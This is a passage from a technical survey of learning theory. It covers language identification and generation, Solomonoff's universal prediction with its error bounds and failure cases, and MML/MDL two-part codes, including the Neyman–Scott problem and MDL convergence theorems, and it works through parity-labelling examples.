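This scheme works because whoever colours the strings knows the target and all its competitors and chooses colours that tell them apart. Programmers don't write comments to distinguish a program from a known list of competitors. The one-bit paper also covers colourings that fix each language's colours without reference to the rest of the collection. Such a colouring exists, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, and no reasonably explicit rule with finitely many colours works. The theorem therefore shows how little information is needed in principle, but gives no reason to think that ordinary annotations supply it.

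### Data that come from no language in the class

All these results assume that the target is in the class. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the examples come from any distribution. The error of a language is the probability that a new example falls outside it, and the learner should find a language whose error is as low as the class allows. Suppose the class contains only parity and "ends in 0". If 95% of the source's strings have an even number of 1s and 60% end in 0, the learner should settle on parity, although 5% of the examples contradict it.

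If some language in the class has the lowest error, a learner's expected excess error can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples. If languages in the class approach the lowest possible error but none reaches it, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. A learner can also meet the goal unhelpfully by accepting every string, which always gives zero error. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore study a stricter goal, in which no smaller language in the class may do as well as the learner's choice. They show that a learner can meet this goal nearly as fast when one of the best languages has a tell-tale set of strings that the source can produce.

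Generation becomes the harder task in this setting. For any learner, some distribution makes its output invalid with probability close to 1 at infinitely many sample sizes. Even finding the best language in the class may not help, because that language can contain infinitely many strings that the source never produces. For a finite class, the error falls exponentially if the source can produce every string of at least one language in the class, along with any number of other strings.

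Other work instead limits the errors or omissions in the data. According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Jain extended Gold's model in 1994 to streams with infinitely many errors but a limit on their density. *Language Generation and Identification from Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) considers texts that omit part of the target, and characterises when a learner can settle on languages that include everything the text presents and nothing outside the target.

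### From possible learners to trained networks

Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that generation is possible even without statistical regularities in the data. But their theorem shows only that some learner succeeds, and that learner relies on a list of candidates, which gradient training does not have. The positive results on lists, traces and agnostic learning have the same limitation.

The impossibility results cover every learner of the relevant kind, including those that use gradient training. But they concern the worst case. Kalavasis and colleagues show that each learner fails on some language in the class, not that a particular network must fail on the language it was trained on. Their definition of support also needs care, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability and so could in principle produce any string.

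Bhattamishra and colleagues deal with this by studying the strings a model can produce when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. They trained transformers on eleven regular languages and extracted an automaton from each model by checking which strings the model could produce and how it would continue a given prefix. The method adds a state only when some string proves that it is needed. For balanced brackets with limited nesting, where the correct automata have up to 86 states, about 100 sampled strings were enough to recover the correct automaton.

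The result was different for parity, defined here as the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. The correct automaton has two states, but the one extracted from an imperfectly trained model was much larger. Comparing the two revealed strings on which the model was wrong. Every string the researchers had sampled from the model was valid, so the samples alone gave no sign that it had learned a different rule. Longer training removed such errors on languages this simple.

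## Predicting as well as any computable rule: Solomonoff's theorem

The learners in the last two sections had to name a language or produce strings from it, but Ray Solomonoff asked only for predictions. In papers from 1964 and 1978, he described a single predictor that works without knowing where its data come from. If some computer program could generate the data, with or without random numbers, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. Its total error is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the source.

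Supporters make large claims for this result. Sterkenburg quotes a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity as saying that Solomonoff's approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane call it "arguably the gold standard predictor" in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). The assumption of computability does look weak, since grammars, labelling rules and physical models can all be written as programs.

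### Averaging the hypotheses

A mixture predictor starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence of observations. Hypothesis i assigns probability μᵢ(x) to the sequence x and has a prior weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

and forecasts that the next symbol will be a with probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x). The same forecasts result from averaging what the hypotheses predict at each step. After each symbol, one multiplies every weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights.

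Suppose the data are the labels of binary strings in order of length, and the list has three hypotheses. "Accept everything" has weight 1/2, parity has weight 1/4, and a hypothesis that treats each label as a fair coin flip also has weight 1/4. If parity is correct, the mixture makes the following forecasts.

| String | Correct label | Probability the mixture gave that label | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
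| the empty string | in | 0.875 | 0.19 |
| 0 | in | 0.929 | 0.11 |
| 1 | out | 0.346 | 1.53 |
| 00 | in | 0.944 | 0.08 |
| 01 | out | 0.971 | 0.04 |
| 10 | out | 0.985 | 0.02 |
| 11 | in | 0.992 | 0.01 |

The third label reduces the weight of "accept everything" to zero and raises parity's to 8/9. The total loss over the seven labels is just under 2 bits, and it stays below 2 bits however long the stream continues. Parity gives the whole sequence of labels probability 1, so its term alone keeps ξ above 1/4 and the loss below −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

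The general proof is just as short. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture on x ≤ loss of hypothesis i on x + log₂(1/wᵢ).

Sterkenburg stresses that this holds for every sequence. The result requires no assumption about the source, which could even be an adversary who knows how the predictor works. If every hypothesis on the list predicts badly, the mixture may too, but it never does much worse than the best of them. Compared with a hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it loses at most 100 extra bits over the infinite stream.

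If the correct rule is deterministic and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a learner that always guesses the label with the higher probability under the mixture makes at most 100 mistakes. The mixture's total log loss is at most 100 bits, and each mistake adds at least 1 bit because the correct label had a probability of 1/2 or less. The enumeration learner might make around 2¹⁰⁰ mistakes on such a rule, because one mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis, while each mistake by the mixture learner eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

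### From log loss to correct probabilities

Proving that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities does require the problem to be realizable, so suppose the data come from a hypothesis μ on the list, with prior weight w. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2018) sets out the main steps of Solomonoff's argument, which uses natural logarithms.

1. The mixture's extra loss compared with μ is at most ln(1/w) on every sequence, so its expected value is also at most ln(1/w).
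2. The total extra loss is the sum of the extra losses at each step. If μ gives the next symbol a the probability p(a) and the mixture gives it q(a), the expected extra loss at that step is the sum of p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all symbols. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. The divergence is never smaller than the sum of the squared gaps (p(a) − q(a))².
4. Adding up the steps, the cumulative squared error is at most ln(1/w).

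Step 3 is easy to check for two symbols. Let p and q be the two probabilities of a 1, so the squared gaps add up to 2(p − q)². The divergence minus 2(p − q)² is zero when q = p, and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the difference can only grow as q moves away from p in either direction.

Because the expected total is finite, the gaps shrink to zero with probability one. The bound on the total also limits the expected number of large gaps. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as for a rule that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. A gap larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such gaps is at most about 6,930. With two symbols, a gap in one probability comes with an equal gap in the other, which halves the limit to about 3,470.

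The actual number is unlikely to be much higher than this limit on its expected value. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove a bound on the probability of a large excess. For the 100-bit rule and two symbols, the chance of more than about 8,930 gaps above 0.1 is at most 1 in 22,000. If the rule is deterministic, the gaps themselves add up to at most 69.3, because 1 − q ≤ ln(1/q). At most 693 of them can therefore exceed 0.1.

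These bounds do not determine when the errors happen. Suppose a mixture gives parity the weight 2⁻¹³⁶ and the rival the weight 2⁻²⁴⁸, which match the lengths of the two Python expressions in the first section. Suppose the labels of all strings up to length 20 have ruled out every other hypothesis. If the rival is correct, the mixture gives the next label a probability of about 2⁻¹¹² and loses 112 bits in a single step. It predicted most of the previous two million labels almost perfectly, and it makes no errors afterwards.

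### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff wanted a list that included every computable source, with simpler sources weighted more heavily. One way to build it is to run a universal machine on a program chosen by coin flips. The machine reads the bits one at a time and writes output as it goes. The prior probability M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x.

If the shortest program for a source has K bits, the first K coin flips spell out that program with probability 2⁻ᴷ. The machine then uses later flips as the source's random numbers, so the source has a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ. Leonid Levin later defined a mixture directly, with weights of 2⁻ᴷ, which add up to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) explains that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

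With this prior, the extra log loss compared with any computable source is at most K bits plus a constant, and the cumulative squared error is at most K ln 2 plus a constant. Both bounds are therefore about ten times as large for a source that takes ten times as many bits to describe. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the squared-error bound for binary sequences as half of K ln 2, because it counts the gap for only one of the two symbols.

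No program can compute these forecasts exactly, and K depends on the choice of universal machine. A later section examines both problems. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a close approximation to the mixture can still make much larger errors on sources with small prior weights. Some programs stop or run forever without producing more output, so the probabilities that M gives to 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The remainder is in effect the probability that the sequence ends. Dividing the two probabilities by their sum gives the normalised predictor.

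The mixture's error is small at most steps but rises again at rare ones. Suppose the data are an endless run of 0s. A program that prints 0s until step n and then prints a 1 needs about K(n) bits, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. Hutter and Muchnik note that the mixture therefore gives a 1 at step n a probability of about 2 to the power −K(n), up to a constant factor. These probabilities have a finite sum, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, and the probability of a 1 rises again at those steps. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the approach to certainty is slower than any computable function. Convergence to parity is slow for the same reason,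 since a rival rule that first departs from parity at a round number needs few extra bits.

A small gap can also be a large relative error when the event is rare. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³). There is a 45% chance that no 1 ever appears. If none does, the mixture's probability of a 1 at step n is at least of order 1/n². The ratio of the forecast to the true probability then grows without limit, even though the gap between them tends to zero.

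### Predicting without choosing a hypothesis

A mixture can predict correctly forever without singling out one hypothesis. If no string longer than 20 ever arrives, parity and the rival assign the same probability to each observed label, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. Solomonoff's prior also includes infinitely many programs for each source, and prediction doesn't require choosing one of them.

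*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that the mixture "merges strongly" with every computable source, which means that its probabilities for all events in the remaining future, not just the next symbol, converge to the true ones. But these events all belong to the same stream. If long strings have probability zero under the true source, correct forecasts of that source's future do not determine the labels of those strings.

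One could turn the mixture into an identifier by choosing the hypothesis with the largest weight at each step. This gives a different learner, covered in the next section, whose error bound is exponentially larger.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. This raises the question of whether every exception is obviously untypical of its source, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. The standard definition of "typical" is Martin-Löf randomness, which requires a sequence to pass every computable test of randomness, including the law of large numbers. In terms of log loss, a sequence is random for a source μ if the universal mixture never beats μ on it by more than some fixed number of bits.

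Hutter and Muchnik proved that, for some universal predictors, convergence fails even on a sequence that is random in this sense. They take a particular random sequence α of fair coin flips, which is incomputable but which a program can approach from below in dictionary order. They define a hypothesis ν that spreads its probability evenly over all sequences that come before α in that order. Whenever the next symbol of α is a 0, a 1 in its place would give a sequence that comes after α, so ν assigns probability 1 to the 0, although the true probability is 1/2.

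Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, ν has also kept enough probability on α to affect the forecasts of a mixture that includes it. A mixture that gives ν a weight of 8/9 and an ordinary universal predictor the remaining 1/9 is still universal, but it gives 0 a probability of at least 2/3 at all those places. Because those places make up a fixed share of the sequence, the forecasts never settle at 1/2. The mixture still satisfies the regret bound because ν's losses where α has a 1 offset its gains from correct guesses.

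Lattimore and Hutter later showed, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) describes the result slightly more narrowly, as covering a wide class of universal predictors. Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, by leaving out most of the hypotheses that lose probability when programs stop. This predictor is no longer universal, and its error bound is much weaker. For the kth source on the list, the bound grows in proportion to k, compared with ln k for the universal mixture.

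This failure matters little in practice, since a fair coin has no chance of producing α. But it means the theorem holds for almost all sequences from a source and cannot be strengthened to cover every sequence that looks typical.

### When only the labels follow a rule

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a computable source generates the whole sequence. In supervised learning, the sequence alternates between inputs and their labels, and only the labels need to follow a simple rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is short, but any realistic probability distribution over films is extremely complex. Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of both together, so it can be very large even though the rule is simple.

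Lattimore and colleagues studied prediction when the inputs are completely arbitrary. In their simplest example, the bits in odd positions can be anything, and each bit in an even position equals the bit before it. They proved that the normalised predictor's probability for the correct even bit tends to 1. The same holds for any computable rule that predicts some of the bits and is always right when it does.

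The proof compares two groups of programs. Programs in the first group obey the rule up to some point and then break it. Cutting such a program off at its first violation makes it print a single finite string, and the programs that print that string have a total weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the string's complexity. Programs in the second group print the correct bit at that point and may then continue in any way. Their total weight exceeds that of the first group by a factor that grows without limit, so the first group's share tends to zero.

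Normalisation is essential here, although it makes no difference to most other results. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of copied bits on which the unnormalised probability of the correct bit does not tend to 1, because at infinitely many steps a substantial share of the weight is on programs that print nothing further.

The claim about the growing factor came from an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it. They prove it with their own method, which also gives the first bounds on the speed of convergence. If a k-bit program decides which bits the rule fixes, the sum of the squared errors on those bits is finite, but the bound on this sum grows exponentially with k. For labelling rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound grows roughly as k³.

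The sum of the errors themselves can be infinite, even if the correct label is always 0. For some sequence of inputs, the total error over the first N labels exceeds a multiple of log N/log log N for infinitely many N. The mixture forecasts the inputs as well as the labels, and these inputs repeatedly lead the stream to points where programs that get the next label wrong still hold a noticeable share of the weight. The probability of an error on the next label tends to zero, but the product of the probabilities of a correct label over all future labels is also zero. However, such inputs are incomputable, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that they have probability zero under every computable source.

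A better solution is to forecast only the labels. Each hypothesis is then a labelling rule that takes the inputs as given, and the mixture averages the rules' forecasts. The regret proof now shows that if the correct rule has weight w, the product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to the correct labels is at least w, whatever the inputs are. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the universal predictor of this kind has a total error of at most k ln 2 plus a constant for a k-bit rule. For a 100-bit rule, the bound is again about 69.3, plus the constant.

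Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the original predictor also learns labels that follow a rule only with some probability. The regret bound for the mixture over labelling rules already covers this case. Suppose random errors flip a tenth of parity's labels. If "parity, with a 10% chance of error" is on the list with weight w, the mixture's total log loss on the noisy labels exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

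## Choosing the hypothesis that compresses best: MML and MDL

A mixture predictor averages all its hypotheses and never names one as correct. Minimum message length (MML) and minimum description length (MDL) lead to a learner that does choose. It looks for the shortest two-part code, a message that first describes a hypothesis and then describes the data given that hypothesis. If a hypothesis takes L bits to describe and gives the data x the probability μ(x), the length of the message in bits is

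L + log₂(1/μ(x)).

With w = 2^(−L) as the prior weight, the message length equals log₂(1/(wμ(x))), so the hypothesis with the largest term in the mixture's sum gives the shortest message. Keeping only that term gives the learner a single rule but makes the guarantee on errors exponentially weaker.

### When a rule costs less than a table

Suppose a sender and a receiver both know all binary strings in order of length, and the sender has to transmit their labels. A lookup table takes one bit per label, not counting the instructions for reading it. The parity rule takes 136 bits, the length of the Python expression in the first section. The message needs no second part, because the rule gives every correct label probability 1.

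| Strings labelled | Number of labels | Table, in bits | Parity, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to length 5 | 63 | 63 | 136 |
| up to length 6 | 127 | 127 | 136 |
| up to length 7 | 255 | 255 | 136 |
| up to length 20 | 2,097,151 | 2,097,151 | 136 |

Parity first gives a shorter message than the table of labels at the 137th label, which belongs to the tenth string of length 7. Before that, a learner that picks the shortest message memorises the labels. The rival rule takes 248 bits, so it is also shorter than the table from the 249th label on, but it stays 112 bits longer than parity as long as both fit the labels.

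If the rival is correct, the first string of length 21 gets a label that parity gave probability 0. No message based on parity can then transmit the data, so the learner switches. With deterministic rules, the learner therefore goes through the hypotheses in order of length and drops each one at its first error. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, points out that this is Gold's learning by elimination, so the earlier limit on changes of hypothesis also limits the number of wrong next-symbol predictions.

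Two-part codes can also handle noise. Suppose random errors flip a tenth of the labels. Under the hypothesis "parity, with a 10% chance of error", each label that agrees with parity takes 0.15 bits and each one that doesn't takes 3.32 bits, for an average of 0.47 bits. If the hypothesis takes 144 bits to describe, 136 for parity and 8 for the error rate, it gives a shorter total code than the table after about 271 labels.

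### How precisely to state a number

The 8 bits for the error rate were an arbitrary choice, and the best number is the one that minimizes the total message length. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 labels are wrong. The data determine the underlying rate only to within about 0.3 percentage points. If the sender chooses from rates spaced one percentage point apart, stating the rate takes between 6 and 7 bits, and the rounding adds about 0.7 bits to the second part. Stating the rate to six decimal places would take 20 bits and shorten the second part by less than one bit. With 100 times as many labels, the best spacing is ten times finer, and stating the rate takes 3.3 more bits. In general, stating a parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, where n is the number of observations.

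This trade-off is at the centre of MML, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968 as a way of sorting data into classes. MML is Bayesian. It requires a prior distribution over the parameters, and the best code is the one with the shortest expected message under that prior. *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott* (Brand, 2016) describes the exact version, strict MML, which divides all possible data sets into groups before any data arrive and assigns one estimate to each group. Larger groups shorten the first part of the message and lengthen the second.

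Finding the best grouping is infeasible in all but a few cases, so people use approximations. The most common is probably Wallace and Freeman's, published in 1987, which sets the precision of each parameter by how sharply the probability of the data changes with that parameter. Even approximations can be slow. Brand cites a paper in which MML took over 400,000 times as long as maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable) on fewer than 1,000 items, though better code might have reduced the difference.

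Jorma Rissanen began the MDL tradition in 1978, also with two-part codes. His later codes use one distribution for a whole family of hypotheses, such as all possible biases of a coin, instead of stating the parameters. Normalised maximum likelihood, for example, gives each data set a probability proportional to the highest probability that any member of the family gives it. For two coin flips, these highest probabilities are 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each mixed result. They add up to 2.5, and dividing by this total gives the code's probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every result then takes 1.32 bits more than it would with the best bias chosen in hindsight. This code needs no prior over biases and doesn't select a particular bias. MDL can use such codes to compare families, such as straight lines and curves, whereas MML always selects a fully specified hypothesis.

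The convergence theorems below concern a simpler learner, which has a list of hypotheses with prior weights and picks the one with the shortest two-part message. Poland and Hutter acknowledge that specialists might not call this MDL in the strict sense, because it allows any prior and its code is slightly longer than necessary. Once the receiver knows the chosen hypothesis, it can rule out all data for which the sender would have chosen another, and a strict code would shorten the second part of the message by excluding those data.

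### The Neyman–Scott problem

Counting the bits needed to state parameters precisely can change the estimate when the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose a laboratory measures each of N rods twice with the same instrument. Each rod's readings follow a normal distribution around its unknown length, with the same variance σ² for all rods. The laboratory wants to estimate σ². This is a case of a problem Neyman and Scott posed in 1948.

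If the two readings of a rod are 10 and 14 millimetres, the best-fitting length is 12. The squared deviations from it add up to 8, which is half the squared difference between the readings. Since the squared difference averages 2σ², each rod adds σ² to the total on average. Maximum likelihood divides the total by the number of readings, two per rod, so its estimate of the variance converges to σ²/2. Measuring more rods doesn't help, because each new rod adds another unknown length to estimate.

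Let S be the total of the squared deviations. Apart from constants, and in natural logarithms, maximum likelihood minimises

2N ln σ + S/(2σ²),

which is smallest at σ² = S/(2N). A two-part message must also state the N lengths. The best spacing between candidate lengths is proportional to σ, so halving σ adds a bit to the description of every rod. This adds −N ln σ to the message, and the total becomes

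N ln σ + S/(2σ²),

which is smallest at σ² = S/N. That estimate converges to the true variance.

Dowe and Wallace reported on such grounds that MML is consistent for this problem, meaning that its estimate converges to the true value, and supporters of MML often use the problem to showcase the method. But the calculation depends on Wallace's prior, in which the lengths are uniformly distributed independently of σ, and σ has a prior density of 1/σ. Brand corrects an error in one of the earlier proofs and confirms that two common approximations to MML are consistent under this prior. It was still unknown whether strict MML is also consistent.

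Brand then considers a prior density of 1/σ^(N+1), under which the spread of the lengths scales with σ. This prior adds N ln σ to the message length, which exactly cancels the precision term. Strict MML and both approximations then give the same wrong answer as maximum likelihood. The prior's influence doesn't fade with more data, as it usually would, because the exponent grows with the number of rods.

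Wallace's prior seems more natural for rods, since their lengths have nothing to do with the instrument's errors. Brand replies that the other prior is not pathological, because the same failure occurs under Wallace's prior if each mean is expressed as a multiple of σ. The success therefore depends on the particular prior and problem. Brand knew of no proof that strict MML is consistent outside a few simple one-parameter cases, where maximum likelihood is also consistent.

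A simpler solution is to use only the difference between the two readings of each rod. This difference doesn't depend on the rod's length, and half its average squared value converges to σ². Maximum likelihood works when applied to these differences alone, but goes wrong when it is used to estimate every length as well.

The fitted parameters of a large network can also absorb noise and make the training error misleadingly low. For the rods, the average squared deviation is σ²/2 on the two readings used for fitting, but it would be 3σ²/2 on a third reading of the same rod. The comparison is limited because a rod's length affects only two readings, whereas a weight in a network can affect the output on every example, so additional data can keep improving the estimate of that weight. MML's correction also came from explicitly counting the bits needed to state each parameter to a given precision,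 together with a suitable prior. Ordinary gradient training doesn't count these bits. The Neyman–Scott problem is a reason to distrust training error as a measure of noise, but it gives no reason to think that a trained network corrects for this as MML can.

### Guarantees for a countable list of hypotheses

The main convergence theorems for MDL assume a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The true hypothesis then has a fixed positive weight w, however much data arrive. These theorems do not cover the Neyman–Scott problem, because its lengths and variance range over a continuum and every new rod adds another unknown.

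Barron and Cover dealt with independent draws from a single distribution in 1991, and Hutter outlines the reasoning. On average, each observation adds a fixed number of bits more to the message based on a wrong hypothesis than to the message based on the truth. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, measured in bits. By the law of large numbers, the total difference eventually exceeds any advantage the wrong hypothesis had in the first part of the message. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the fair-coin hypothesis adds an average of about 0.53 extra bits per flip, so an advantage of 100 bits disappears after about 188 flips. A refinement of the argument covers infinitely many wrong hypotheses at once and shows that the learner eventually selects the truth.

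Poland and Hutter dropped the assumption of independence and asked how large the prediction errors can be. They define three ways of forecasting and prove error bounds for two of them, called static and dynamic. A static learner finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. A dynamic learner finds the shortest message for the data followed by each possible next symbol, and compares the lengths. If the message for a 1 is one bit shorter than the message for a 0, the 1 gets twice the probability. For the dynamic learner, after scaling the probabilities to add up to 1, they prove that

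cumulative squared error ≤ 1/w + ln(1/w).

*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives a bound of 21/w for the static learner, where w is the hypothesis's weight. The mixture's bound is only ln(1/w). For a hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 69.3 for the mixture and about 10³⁰ for the dynamic learner.

The term ln(1/w) arises as it does for the mixture, because the shortest message is at most log₂(1/w) bits longer than the true hypothesis's log loss. The much larger term comes from the scaling. The shortest messages for the two continuations can use different hypotheses, so the probabilities they give the continuations can add up to more than 1 before scaling. These excesses add up to at most 1 over the whole stream if each history is weighted by the value its shortest message gives it. But the expected error weights each history by its true probability,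 which can be up to 1/w times as large.

An example by Poland and Hutter shows that the larger bound is not just an artefact of the proof. It has 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights. The true one predicts an endless run of 1s. Each of the other 1,023 predicts a different number of 1s, from 0 to 1,022, followed by 0s forever.

At each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts that the 0s start now, and the true hypothesis predicts a 1. Both have weight 1/1,024, so the messages for the two continuations are equally long. The dynamic learner therefore gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. Its squared error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 at each of these steps, for a total of 511.5.

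The mixture's forecast depends on how many surviving hypotheses predict each symbol. When k hypotheses survive, it gives a 0 the probability 1/k, so its squared error is 2/k². As k falls from 1,024 to 2, these errors add up to 2(1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/1,024²), or about 1.29. The static learner's result depends on how it breaks ties, since all the surviving hypotheses have equally long messages. It makes no errors if it picks the true one, but if it always picks the one whose 0s start soonest, it wrongly forecasts a 0 with certainty 1,023 times in a row, for a total squared error of 2,046.

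Classes of biased coins can also produce a total error of order 1/w. In one example from *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, the true coin is fair, and N others land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2, all with equal weights. The static learner's forecasts for heads then have a cumulative squared error of at least (N − 4)/84. The error per step falls in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, which the paper describes as tolerable in practice, whereas with the 1,024 sequences it stays at the same level until all the wrong hypotheses are gone. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) also proves that mild conditions on the prior bring the bound for coins close to the mixture's. For families with continuous parameters, the total error of both MDL and the mixture typically grows like ln n, if MDL uses a suitable prior.

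Hutter proved in 2009 that the static learner, like the mixture, merges strongly with the truth. This means that, with probability one, the total variation distance between its probabilities and the true ones tends to zero. That distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any event in the rest of the stream. The theorem assumes only that the list of hypotheses is countable and contains the truth.

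For a finite list of hypotheses, the proof uses the ratio Q(x)/P(x) for each hypothesis Q, where P is the truth. As the data x grow, this ratio approaches a limit with probability one.

1. If the limit is zero, the message based on Q eventually becomes longer than the one based on P, and the learner stops choosing Q.
2. If the limit is positive, Q's probabilities for the future converge to P's, so the learner can go on choosing Q without harm.

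The argument needs one more step when the list is infinite, because the learner might keep switching to ever more complex hypotheses. Hutter shows that the probability that it chooses hypotheses beyond place m infinitely often is at most their total weight divided by w. This bound tends to zero as m increases.

The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. Suppose the list contains only two hypotheses, an endless run of 1s and a run of n 1s followed by 0s, and the second is true. A learner that prefers the first will wrongly predict 1s forever until it sees a 0 at step n + 1, and n can be arbitrarily large.

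As with the mixture over labelling rules, the result covers labelled examples with arbitrary inputs, as long as future inputs don't affect earlier labels. Hutter notes that one could also train a predictor on enough data, stop training, and use it from then on. The guarantee then applies to the rest of the same stream.

All these results assume that the truth is on the list. Hutter calls it an exaggeration to say that MDL, unlike Bayesian methods, works without this assumption. One can use MDL without it, but the question is "whether this is any good", and the truth must at least be close to some hypothesis on the list. If the labels are noisy and no hypothesis on the list is correct, the learner can fail badly. The results also assume that the learner finds the shortest message, although Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* that the total error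 stays finite if the learner's message is always within a fixed number of bits of the shortest.

### When the choice settles

An MDL learner identifies the truth in the limit if its choice stops changing and the final choice is correct. With deterministic rules, this happens whenever the data eventually contradict every wrong rule. With independent draws from one distribution, it happens with probability one. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* credits Barron with a more general sufficient condition, which is that an infinite stream would distinguish any two hypotheses on the list with certainty. Coins that land heads with probability 0.50 and 0.51 meet this condition because their long-run frequencies differ.

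Without such a condition, the learner can settle on a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the true source produces only 0s and has a prior weight of 1/8. The other hypothesis has a weight of 7/8 and assigns probability 2⁻ᵗ to a 1 at step t, so it assigns a probability of about 0.29 to an endless run of 0s. The message based on the true hypothesis is always 3 bits long, while the one based on the wrong hypothesis never reaches 2 bits. The learner therefore keeps the wrong hypothesis forever, although its forecasts rapidly converge to the correct ones.

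The learner's choice can also keep changing. Poland and Hutter describe two hypotheses under which the probability that the next symbol is 1 approaches certainty. The first assigns probabilities 3/4, 3/4, 15/16, 15/16, ..., and the second assigns 1/2, 7/8, 7/8, 31/32, .... On a run of 1s, the probability that the second assigns to the whole run falls relative to the first's at odd steps and rises at even steps. The ratio of these two probabilities converges, but it crosses its limit at every step. If the prior weights exactly offset that limit, the learner switches between the two hypotheses forever. Its forecasts still converge because the two hypotheses' predictions become more and more alike.

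Hutter shows that we can't, in general, avoid this by grouping hypotheses that no amount of data can separate and asking the learner to identify only the group. Suppose two hypotheses make the same predictions after a first symbol of 1, but describe coins with different biases after a 0. Whether data can separate them depends on the first symbol, so no grouping made in advance is right for both cases.

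*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* proves that the choice does settle, with probability one, if every hypothesis treats the symbols as independent and gives each symbol a probability that is either zero or at least some fixed minimum. Deterministic sequences meet these conditions, and so does a source that alternates between fair coin flips and the binary digits of π. Without independence, the choice can fail to settle. The paper constructs a hypothesis whose forecasts depend on earlier symbols, and pairs it with a fair coin as the true source. With probability at least 3/4, the learner then keeps switching between hypotheses.

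With labelled examples, the learner's choice may settle simply because no input distinguishes two rules. If the learner never sees a string longer than 20 and is choosing only between parity and the rival, it keeps parity forever, even if the rival is correct.

### Why one-part codes can fail with random data

A learner could also skip describing a hypothesis separately and look for the shortest program whose output begins with the data. Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, studied predictions from such one-part codes. If the shortest program that also prints a particular next symbol is b bits longer, that symbol gets probability 2⁻ᵇ.

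When a program of K bits prints the whole stream, this method works in the limit. Each time the correct next symbol gets a probability below 1, the shortest program grows by at least one bit. Its length never exceeds K, so this happens at most K times. The method is weaker on wrong symbols, because the probabilities of the possible next symbols don't have to add up to 1. The wrong symbols' probabilities tend to zero, but the bound on their sum over the stream is 2ᴷ. For a 500-bit program, this bound allows a wrong symbol to also have probability 1 for the first 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

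With random data, the forecasts may never converge. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the only possible probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/8, every forecast is wrong by at least 1/8, because the nearest available values are 1/4 and 1/2. Scaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and others, but nothing between 1/3 and 1/2, so forecasts for a coin that lands heads with probability 5/12 are always wrong by at least 1/12. A two-part code avoids this because "heads with probability 3/8" can itself be one of the hypotheses.

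These errors can also lead to bad decisions. Hutter shows that a learner that acts on the one-part forecasts can have an expected loss nearly 20% above the lowest possible at every step. This happens for some sources and some choices among three or more actions.

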